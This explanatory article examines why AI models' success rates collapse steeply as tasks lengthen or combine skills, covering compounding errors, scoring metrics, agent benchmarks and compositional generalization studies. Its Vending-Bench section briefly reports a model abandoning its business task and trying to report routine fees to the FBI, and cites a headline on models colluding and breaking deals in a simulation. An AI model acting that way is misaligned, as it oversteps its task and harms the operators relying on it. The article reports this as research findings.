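# Sudden performance collapse in AI models, and why smooth benchmark curves mislead deployment decisions

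## What is a sudden performance collapse, and how does it differ from gradual decline?

A sudden performance collapse is a steep fall in an AI model's success rate when tasks of one kind become only slightly harder. The model solves almost every task up to some size and almost none a little beyond it. Researchers have recorded such falls in arithmetic, counting, puzzles and planning, mostly in large language models. These are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they produce text one small piece (a token) at a time. Collapses matter in practice because people often judge whether a model is fit for a job by its average test score, which can look good even when the job includes tasks beyond the size at which the model starts to fail.

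*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. Some of the problems were multiplications in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6. There were 50 problems for each length from one digit to ten, and each model had 32 separate attempts at each problem. One small model, a 7-billion-parameter offshoot of DeepSeek's R1, solved 94% of the three-digit problems at least once, but only 26% of the four-digit problems, and none of its first attempts at the four-digit problems was right. The schoolbook method takes nine digit-by-digit products for three-digit numbers and sixteen for four-digit numbers, so the work less than doubled. Some of the failures may come from the limit of 10,240 tokens per answer, since base-7 multiplications took an average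 of 7,391 tokens across the eight models.

### The success curve

The number of digits is the difficulty parameter here, meaning a number that sets how hard a task is without changing the kind of task. For other tasks, it might be the number of disks in a puzzle or steps in a plan. The success curve plots the probability that a model solves a task against the difficulty parameter. A cliff is a drop in that curve from high to low over a small increase in difficulty.

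Everything else has to stay fixed along the curve, including the number of attempts allowed. Another of the models that Liu and colleagues tested got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts. Formatting also affects scores. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how far 205 models could count a row of identical items. One leading model counted the letter "a" correctly up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs did.

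Most success curves flatten at both ends. The plateau at the easy end is often slightly below 100% because models make occasional slips. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip and did not mark the end of reliable counting. The plateau at the hard end is the guessing floor, the success rate expected from luck alone. It is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to zero for multiplication. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) puts the chance of guessing the product of two *n*-digit numbers at 10^(−2*n*), or one in ten thousand for two-digit numbers.

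A logistic curve, the S-shaped curve familiar from statistics, joins the two flat stretches:

P(d) = f + (u − f) / (1 + e^((d − m)/s))

Here *d* is the difficulty, *u* the plateau and *f* the floor. The collapse point *m* is the difficulty at which success has fallen halfway from plateau to floor. The parameter *s* determines the steepness of the fall and therefore the transition width, the range of difficulty over which success falls from high to low. If "high" means 80% of the way up from floor to plateau and "low" means 20%, the width is 2 ln 4 times *s*, or about 2.8*s*.

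Two hypothetical models take a test with ten levels of difficulty and the same number of tasks at each. Both have a plateau of 100%, a floor of zero and a collapse point midway between levels 5 and 6, and both average 50%. The model with the gentle curve (*s* = 2) scores 90% on level 1, 78% on level 3, 56% on level 5, 44% on level 6 and 10% on level 10. The model with the steep curve (*s* = 0.2) scores about 100% through level 4, 92% on level 5, 8% on level 6 and about zero from level 7 on. For work at level 4, the steep model is much the better choice, scoring 100% against 68%. At level 6 it is nearly useless, while the gentle model still solves 44% of the tasks.

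Measured performance curves range from sudden drops to gradual declines. In Dai and Fan's counting test, the range over which success fell from above 0.8 to below 0.2 was typically a tenth of the count at which the model failed. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and then failed within a narrow band. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an even sharper drop in an older model, GPT-4o Mini, on chains of arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. It scored 100% on chains of one to four steps and 0% from five steps on. The full-sized DeepSeek-R1 declined more slowly at multiplication. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that it always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits, had mixed results from seven to twelve, and almost always failed beyond twelve. There is no agreed width below which a drop counts as sudden,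 so the difference between sudden collapse and gradual decline is one of degree.

The logistic curve is only a convenient description, and some data do not fit any single smooth decline. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on adding increasingly long numbers and found that accuracy fell with length but sometimes rose temporarily. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on plain addition was too erratic to fit their formula. When they made the model follow one fixed procedure for adding, the results fit. They suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers grew. If so, the plain-addition data combine several success curves.

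### Steepness depends on the axis

How abrupt a fall looks depends on what the horizontal axis measures. Raju and Netrapalli point out that their error formula keeps its form when difficulty is multiplied by a constant, so changing the unit is harmless. The choice of measure becomes a problem when one measure of difficulty grows much faster than another.

The Tower of Hanoi is the standard example. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on it and three other puzzles, and found that accuracy fell to zero as the puzzles grew. The paper plots accuracy against puzzle size, which for Hanoi is the number of disks. But *n* disks need at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In another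 of the puzzles, *n* red and *n* blue checkers trade places along a line. This takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, which grows far more slowly.

Now imagine a solver that gets each move right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, and fails the puzzle if it makes any mistake. Its success curve looks quite different on the three axes:

| Horizontal axis | 80% success | 50% success | 20% success | Width divided by collapse point |
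|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 223 | 693 | 1,609 | 2.0 |
| Checkers of each colour | 14 | 25 | 39 | 1.0 |
| Disks | 7.8 | 9.4 | 10.7 | 0.3 |

The solver is the same in every row. Its success rate declines gradually when plotted against the number of moves, with each extra move lowering it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The decline looks much steeper when plotted against the number of disks, from 77% at eight disks to 13% at eleven, because the disk count is in effect a logarithmic scale of the number of moves. A steep drop on a plot by puzzle size is therefore weak evidence that anything inside the model failed at that size.

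The axis also affects where the collapse seems to happen. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) places the threshold where the success curve is steepest. For the imaginary solver, that would be the first move if the axis counts moves, but about ten disks, or a thousand moves, if it counts disks. The point where success has fallen by half is the same puzzle on either axis, which is a good reason to prefer it as the threshold.

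Sometimes the obvious variable to plot accuracy against is a poor measure of how much work a problem takes. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) replaces digit length with an "arithmetic load", the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits, and finds that accuracy is often near zero above a load of 100. Multiplying 3,000,000 by 2,000,000 has a load of 28, while multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros has a load of 64. Plotting accuracy by digit length would group the easy problem with hard ones and blur any sudden drop.

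### Sudden gains and mid-run breakdowns

In the collapses described so far, the model stays the same and the tasks get harder. People also speak of sudden change when the tasks stay the same and a score jumps from near zero because developers made the model larger or trained it for longer. Researchers often call such jumps emergent abilities. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* describes an example that involves training rather than size. Its models first learned multiplication from examples of which only a minority, in some runs one in ten, showed the full working. When they then had to give their likeliest answer, they were almost never right. Further training that rewarded correct answers took them to 100%. The models already had much of the skill before this further training, because they had been producing a mixture of short guesses and long,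 correct solutions, and the reward made the long ones more likely.

A sudden gain can also occur when the collapse point moves steadily toward harder problems from one model to the next, because a task just beyond the old point goes from almost never solved to almost always solved. Multiplication has followed this pattern. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while the later o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 made no mistakes in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test that goes up to nine digits by nine. The test uses only seven products, most of them with digits in counting order, so it shows that the limit has moved but not where it is now. Scoring can also exaggerate a jump. Dai and Fan warn that measures with a built-in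 threshold can artificially create sharp transitions, so they estimated each model's limit from its entire record of right and wrong counts.

A breakdown partway through a long run is a different kind of failure because it happens within a single attempt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* hid a fact in about 120,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model to find it. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 95 of 100 trials, but it occasionally produced incoherent text, including stray passages of Chinese. The useful measure for such events is the hazard, the chance of failing at the next moment given success so far. If the hazard is small and constant, the success rate falls gently as runs get longer, even if each breakdown is abrupt. A cliff can also occur without any visible breakdown, since a model can finish every attempt coherently and get every answer wrong.

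### What a benchmark score averages

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the usual score is the percentage of tasks solved. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, that score is an average over the success curve:

score = Σ w(d) · P(d)

where *w*(*d*) is the share of tasks at difficulty *d*. The makers of the benchmark choose these shares, deliberately or through whatever problems they happen to collect. The choice can matter as much as the model. Suppose that four tasks in five come from levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level test described earlier. The two imaginary models, tied at 50% before, now score 79% with the cliff and 65% without it.

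Most benchmarks also mix several kinds of difficulty. Patil and colleagues argue that you can't tell from a single score whether a problem was too deeply nested, had too many parts to track or required too long a chain of steps, so they varied nine such factors one at a time. They found that a model has a separate limit for each. All seven of their models handled sums of up to 12 small products perfectly and collapsed between 20 and 30, so on that factor Llama 3 8B, one of the smallest, did as well as a model thirty times its size. But when the problem had two parts and each part became longer, Llama 3 8B was the first to fail. A score that merged the two factors would show it as somewhat weaker overall, which would be of little use to someone whose problems are all of one type.

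In real use, a model will face a different mix of tasks. The person deciding whether to deploy it needs to know where the collapse point lies on the axis along which those tasks vary, and how often the tasks will come near it. The transition width determines how much warning they will get. A model with a gentle curve makes noticeable errors well below its collapse point, but a trial of the steep model at level 4 would find nothing wrong, even though that model fails almost completely at level 6.

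Some failures are easy to miss. In Dai and Fan's counting test, Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors past its limit, and in 32 of them the answer was too low by exactly 100. The last digit stayed correct throughout.

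## How can a small error rate produce a sudden collapse?

A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, that its mistakes are independent of one another, and that a single mistake spoils the result. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(n) = p^n

Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

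n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

The success rate falls to 50% at about 69 steps when step accuracy is 99%, and at about 693 steps when it is 99.9%. The decline is gradual, and at 99% step accuracy the success rate falls from 80% at 22 steps to 20% at 160.

The same error rate looks like a cliff when the axis counts Tower of Hanoi disks, because *N* disks need at least 2^*N* − 1 moves:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
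|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | about zero | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about zero | 2% |

A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the puzzle's size, usually solves the five-disk puzzle but almost never solves the nine-disk one. Adding a disk means solving the previous puzzle twice, once to move the old tower out of the way and once to move it back on top of the new disk, so each extra disk roughly squares the success rate. Squaring lowers a 97% success rate only to 94%, which a tester might not notice, but it lowers a 28% rate to 8%.

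*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why its small models learned one puzzle and not another. In Block World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the number of moves grows only in proportion to the size of the puzzle. The best model, trained on sizes one to seven, stayed above 93% through size seven and slipped to 75% at size ten. On the Tower of Hanoi, it solved only the one-disk puzzle. The formula explains that second result poorly, because two disks need only three moves, and a model that always fails within three moves doesn't have a small error rate.

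### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula for any required success rate *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When the step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A one-point gain in accuracy therefore adds more length when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 81% increases the length from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while going from 98% to 99% increases it from 34 steps to 69.

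Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. If each new model in a series handled tasks twice as long as the last, starting from a single step, their step accuracies would be 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Someone looking only at these figures would think improvement was running out.

A stricter success requirement makes the longest usable task much shorter. If a task must succeed 90% of the time, it can have at most 10 steps at 99% accuracy per step, or 105 steps at 99.9%.

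The gains look much more modest when plotted by number of disks. For a model of this kind, cutting the error rate to a tenth moves the collapse point from about 6.1 disks to 9.4. The collapse remains about as abrupt, with a transition width of just under three disks in both cases.

### How sharp a fall can compounding explain?

The formula also limits how abruptly success can fall as the number of steps grows. Whatever the value of *p*, a task must have ln(0.2)/ln(0.8), or about 7.2, times as many steps for success to fall from 80% to 20%. If the same fall happens over a much smaller increase in steps, it needs another explanation.

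Two of the sharpest measured falls are too steep for a constant error rate to explain. Patil and colleagues recorded GPT-4o Mini dropping from 100% to 0% success between four and five arithmetic steps. A constant error rate that allowed 90% success at four steps would still allow 88% at five. In Dai and Fan's counting test, the fall spanned a tenth of the count at which the model failed, whereas a constant chance of error on each item would have spread it over several times that count.

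The error rate itself may rise as the solver works through the steps. If the chance of a mistake is 0.1% on the first step, 0.2% on the second, and so on, the success rate falls to 80% at about 21 steps, 50% at 37 and 20% at 56. With a constant error rate that also gave 50% success at 37 steps, the fall from 80% to 20% would run from 12 steps to 86. The steady rise makes the fall steeper, but not nearly steep enough to explain the GPT-4o Mini result. That would take an abrupt change in how well the model performs the steps, or in how many steps it actually has to perform.

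### What all-or-nothing scoring adds

The multiplication in the formula comes from the scoring rule as much as from the model. Under all-or-nothing scoring, an answer with one wrong digit gets the same score as gibberish. The scoring rule's role was central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had described as impossible to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

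In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric had produced many of these jumps. Suppose the chance of getting each digit right rises smoothly through four successive models, from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%. On sums with five-digit answers, the models would get the whole answer right 3%, 17%, 59% and 95% of the time. The average number of wrong digits per answer would be 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05. Both metrics score the same outputs, but only the first makes it look as if an ability appeared partway through.

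Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family by having the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by how many tokens had to change to make each answer correct, performance improved smoothly. Larger test sets also showed that the small models did better than chance, which earlier tests had been too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the option the model rates most probable is correct. The researchers also deliberately produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks by counting a network as successful only if it classified every image in a group correctly.

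That argument is about larger models, but it applies equally to harder tasks. If the 99% Hanoi solver received credit for each correct move, it would score about 99% at every puzzle size. It would average 0.3 mistakes on five disks and 5 on nine.

Many real tasks, however, are all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right account, and a Hanoi solution with an illegal move isn't a solution. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on chains of up to 20 linked jobs involving requests to web services. On tasks that at least one model could pass, 77% of the failed runs left the data in the correct final state and went wrong only in the answer they returned. Partial credit would give those runs high scores, but a program that needed the answer couldn't use it.

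Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want from a system, and they don't claim that emergent abilities are impossible. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. I think the two kinds of score serve different purposes when studying sudden drops in performance. All-or-nothing scoring shows how often a user would get a usable result, but it can't show by itself whether the model got worse at individual steps, which partial credit does.

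### Does step accuracy stay constant?

Sinha and colleagues tested this by measuring how long a model could carry out a plan when given both the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

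They ran the test on open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma3 family, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models, with 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, fewer than half the runs were still free of errors, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. If step accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95% or lower to produce that result. Measured accuracy fell as the turns went by. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge or planning.

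Accuracy could have fallen because the prompt grew longer or because it contained the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct record, but they too became less accurate when the record contained errors.

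By contrast, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept a steady accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing older turns from the prompt also helped models that didn't reason first, but this works only when the next step doesn't depend on the deleted turns. Telling models to recheck their earlier work helped some of them at first, but the checking used up the available space and introduced new arithmetic errors.

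Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent can recover from a mistake. An agent that becomes less accurate after a wrong entry is less likely to notice it, correct it and finish the job. Self-conditioning can't explain why flawless runs become rare, because it starts only after the first error.

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues had the models add up a list of words in a single turn, and searched for the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were constant and independent, those results would imply step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would then account for an eighteenfold difference in length. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. Adding a list is also unusually easy because the additions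 can be done in any order, although the researchers saw a similar pattern when models had to multiply chains of small matrices.

### Independent errors and real agents

A formula that allows for changing error rates is only slightly more complicated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the single *p* with a separate hazard λ for each step:

S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_N)

If every hazard is the same, this reduces to *p*^*n*. The paper uses this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and dependence between errors can make the success rate much higher or lower than predicted.

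Dependence between mistakes can raise the chance of success. A run of 100 steps with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of containing no mistakes if the mistakes are independent. If they come in bursts of five, with the same overall error rate, there are only a fifth as many bursts as there were separate mistakes. The chance of a flawless run therefore rises to about 82%, though the runs that do go wrong contain far more mistakes.

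Wan and colleagues found that models completed chains of jobs much more often than they would if each job succeeded or failed independently. Their 19 models passed 93% of the jobs when they did them one at a time, which predicts a 23% pass rate for 20-job chains (93% to the power of 20). The models passed 74% of these chains, or 61% if the tasks that no model could pass are included. Across the chains, the observed rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the rates for the separate jobs. Some of this gap arises because the final job doesn't depend on every earlier one and the grader checks only those that matter, so a 20-job chain contains fewer than 20 necessary steps.

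*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a steeper fall for some models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were constant and independent, it would have completed 33.0% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents tend to stick with a wrong starting assumption. The average over all ten models fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones, then levelled off at 52% on very long ones. Constant, independent errors can't produce that levelling-off if the tasks differ only in length.

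In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 records of agents doing software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. After that mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the error. In the software and computer-use runs, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Software agents often recovered from mistakes they hadn't noticed, because error messages and test results put them back on course.

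This doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, a difficult task could cause both. Sinha and colleagues' experiment provides stronger causal evidence because they planted the errors themselves, but they used a much simpler task. They also reviewed published records of failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. They acknowledge that it is hard to say objectively which steps in such runs are correct.

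### Runs that go well or derail

The most vivid examples of dependent errors come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. The model starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. Every task is easy, but a run can last 2,000 messages. Each model had five runs.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person in a single attempt. It sold an average of 1,560 items, but none in its worst run. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 831 items and also had a run with no sales. If the mistakes in a run were independent, good and bad luck would largely cancel out over 2,000 messages, and five runs by the same model would end up fairly close together. Five runs are a small sample, and early profits can pay for later growth, which would widen the gaps between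 runs. But neither explains how a model that usually sells hundreds of items can sell nothing.

In the run records, the model treated goods as delivered on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, before they had arrived. Its attempt to stock the machine then failed. Waiting a few hours and trying again could have solved the problem, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model later began typing its tool commands as ordinary text, so none of them ran for about 1,300 messages. Most derailed runs never recovered, but in one, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed the date on an old email, found the stock and resumed sales.

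A full memory doesn't seem to cause the collapse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after filling the 30,000 tokens of history available to it, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped an average of 86 days before filling them. Across the models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, draws on this experiment and others to argue that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption, not an established law. In the alternative it describes, some runs go well and others derail, and researchers can't yet reliably predict the trigger. This makes deploying an agent harder, because a handful of successful trials may show no sign of this kind of failure.

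Newer models earn much more. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor test that covers a full simulated year with less reliable suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs of that test, according to Futurism. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version with competing machines. Higher averages are a real improvement, but they don't show how often a run still derails.

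### A sharp fall with partial credit

*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models on a task that gives partial credit, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain a sudden fall. The models wrote programs to build chain-reaction machines with 4 to 13 steps in a 3D simulation, using parts such as ramps, dominoes and seesaws. An AI judge scored each link in the chain from 0 to 10, and the machine's score was the average over its links.

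The results, published in October 2026, differed between models and between ways of running the same model. Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps when it received the task directly and wrote its program in one go. Scores declined more gradually for GPT-6 Astra under the same conditions, and for Fable 5.1 inside Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run and revise its programs. In both of these gradual cases, scores at 13 steps were roughly a fifth of those for short machines. The smallest decline was GPT-6 Astra's in Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent tool.

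Even with partial credit, scores should fall somewhat on longer machines, because a broken link stops everything after it. If that were the only problem, the first few links of a 13-step machine would work as well as those of a four-step machine, and the long machine's average would stay above about a quarter of the short one's. The fall to a fifth is slightly more than broken links can explain, which suggests that the models also built the early parts of long machines less well, perhaps because they had to fit more parts together at once.

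Where Fable 5.1's sharp drop occurs is less certain. The test used 850 parts, or about ten machines of each length, so a few unusually hard five-step machines could have made the drop look steeper. The difference between the two ways of running the model is easier to trust because it appears across the whole set. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.84 out of 10 on its own, even after another model had repaired the programs that crashed, and 4.08 inside Claude Code.

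## Why do models fail on new combinations of skills they already have?

A model can also fail because familiar steps come in an unfamiliar combination. A person who knows how to sort a list and how to reverse one can do both in a row without practising the pair. Researchers call the ability to solve new combinations of parts seen in training compositional generalization. Neural networks have often failed at it while handling the separate parts almost perfectly. They may be matching new problems to patterns from training without having learned the underlying rule, or they may have learned a correct method but carry it out unreliably. Retrying and rechecking can catch mistakes in applying a rule, but they can't supply one the model never learned.

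### Early tests with artificial languages

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, tested how networks handle new combinations of familiar skills, using a small artificial language called SCAN. The network turns commands into sequences of actions. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing the action three times, so "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. SCAN's thirteen words generate 20,910 commands.

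When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest, the best network scored 99.8%. When they trained on all commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on longer ones, the best score was 20.8%, though length alone can cause a drop like that. In the hardest test, the training data included "jump" only as a command on its own, but included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. The best network then got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

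Withholding the combinations of "turn left" in the same way reduced accuracy far less, and the best network scored 90.3%. The command "walk left" also produces a left turn, so the training data still contained that action within many longer sequences, whereas it contained jumps only on their own. Adding eight combined "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy on new "jump" combinations to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. Even the successful networks had odd gaps. For example, one handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

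These were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported much better SCAN results from a recurrent network with a new architecture. Convolutional networks also did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors weren't systematic, which suggests they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization.

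A later test, Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), requires a model to translate English sentences into a formal notation for their meaning. In one part, a phrase such as "the cake on the plate" appears in training only as the object of a sentence, and the model must then handle it as the subject. New sentence structures like this were harder than new words in familiar structures, and almost no model made progress on some of them. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that three incidental details of the notation strongly affected the scores. Some of the apparent failure to understand sentences may therefore have come from the awkward answer format.

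### Multiplication drawn as a graph

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known study of the problem in large language models. It represents each task as a computation graph, a diagram with a point for every intermediate value and arrows to it from the values used to calculate it. To work out 7 × 49, for example, the solver multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, writes down 3 and carries 6, then multiplies 7 by 4, adds the 6 to get 34, and puts 34 in front of the 3 to make 343. The graph's depth is the number of steps on the longest route from the input digits to the answer. Its width reflects how many intermediate results the solver must keep track of at once.

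GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all did worse as the graphs grew. On multiplication, accuracy was near 100% for the smallest numbers. It was 55% for ChatGPT and 59% for GPT-4 on three-digit by three-digit problems, and approached zero for the largest sizes tested, up to five digits by five. Accuracy declined in the same way on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on a task that asks for the highest-scoring set of numbers from a list when no two may be neighbours.

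Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications of up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It became almost perfect on new problems of those sizes, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on problems of up to three digits by two with full written working gave the same result. Continuing to train long after accuracy had levelled off didn't help with larger problems either, and cost $50,000 with answers alone and $40,000 with working. Covering every size up to five digits by five would take about 9.1 billion examples, at an estimated cost of $12 million without working and $700 million with it.

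To find out why the model still solved some unfamiliar problems, Dziri and colleagues searched the training data for matching pieces of graph. For each value in a solution, they took the whole chain of calculations behind it and counted how often that chain occurred in training. The chains occurred significantly more often for problems the model solved than for problems it got wrong. The researchers conclude that the model was stitching together remembered pieces. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the difference may come from the measure itself. The paper defines the chains by the working the model produced, and working that contains a wrong value can't match training examples that were all correct.

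Multiplication problems with four digits by two give stronger evidence of pattern matching. The model's training on written working included no problems of this size. In 82.3% of the cases where the final answer was right, the working contained at least one error, so the model can't have reached those answers by correctly following its written steps. Dziri and colleagues suspect that it had seen many of the questions with their answers in its original training data.

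Shortcuts can also produce part of an answer. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. The models often got these digits right even when the rest of the answer was wrong.

### How early errors spread

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the mistakes in the models' intermediate steps into three types. A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs, such as 7 × 9 = 62. A propagation error is a correct calculation applied to a value that was already wrong. A restoration error is a correct value from an incorrect calculation. Almost all values in the first layers of the graph were fully correct, but that share fell steeply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones.

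They take this to mean that the models could perform single steps but couldn't combine them. The result fits unreliable execution at least as well. One early mistake makes every later value that depends on it wrong, even if the model performs all the remaining steps correctly. Those later errors are propagation errors, which by definition are steps the model performed correctly from a wrong input.

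The paper backs up its account with a proof that extends the *p*^*n* calculation to allow for lucky recoveries. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and *c* an upper limit on the chance that a wrong value becomes right again. The probability *s* of having the correct value after *n* steps then satisfies

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c) · s_(n−1) + c

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, this upper limit falls towards 9% as the task gets longer. The result applies to anything that repeats a step with a fixed error rate, including a person with pencil and paper, so it can't show that language models lack the rule for multiplication.

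### The same logic problems, sampled in two ways

A cleaner experiment keeps the number of steps the same and changes only which problems the model sees. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, using simple logic problems and BERT, an early transformer. For example, if Alice is smart, anyone smart is evil and anyone evil is sad, is Alice sad? This problem has a depth of two because solving it means applying two rules. Depths in the study ranged from zero to six.

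The researchers first showed that BERT could do the task. They set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction, and this version solved every problem up to depth ten. If BERT failed after ordinary training, it would therefore be because it hadn't learned the method.

The researchers generated training problems in two ways. In "rule-priority" sampling, they chose facts and rules at random and then worked out which conclusions followed. In "label-priority" sampling, they first decided at random which statements would be true and then chose facts and rules to fit. Both methods cover the whole range of problems and use the same rules of logic. Random guessing would get half of the answers right.

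| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

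The model that had 95.5% accuracy at depth six had 57.3% on problems of the same depth from the other sampling method, so accumulating errors can't explain the drop. They also can't explain the bottom row, where accuracy was lowest at depth two and then rose as the chains of deduction got longer.

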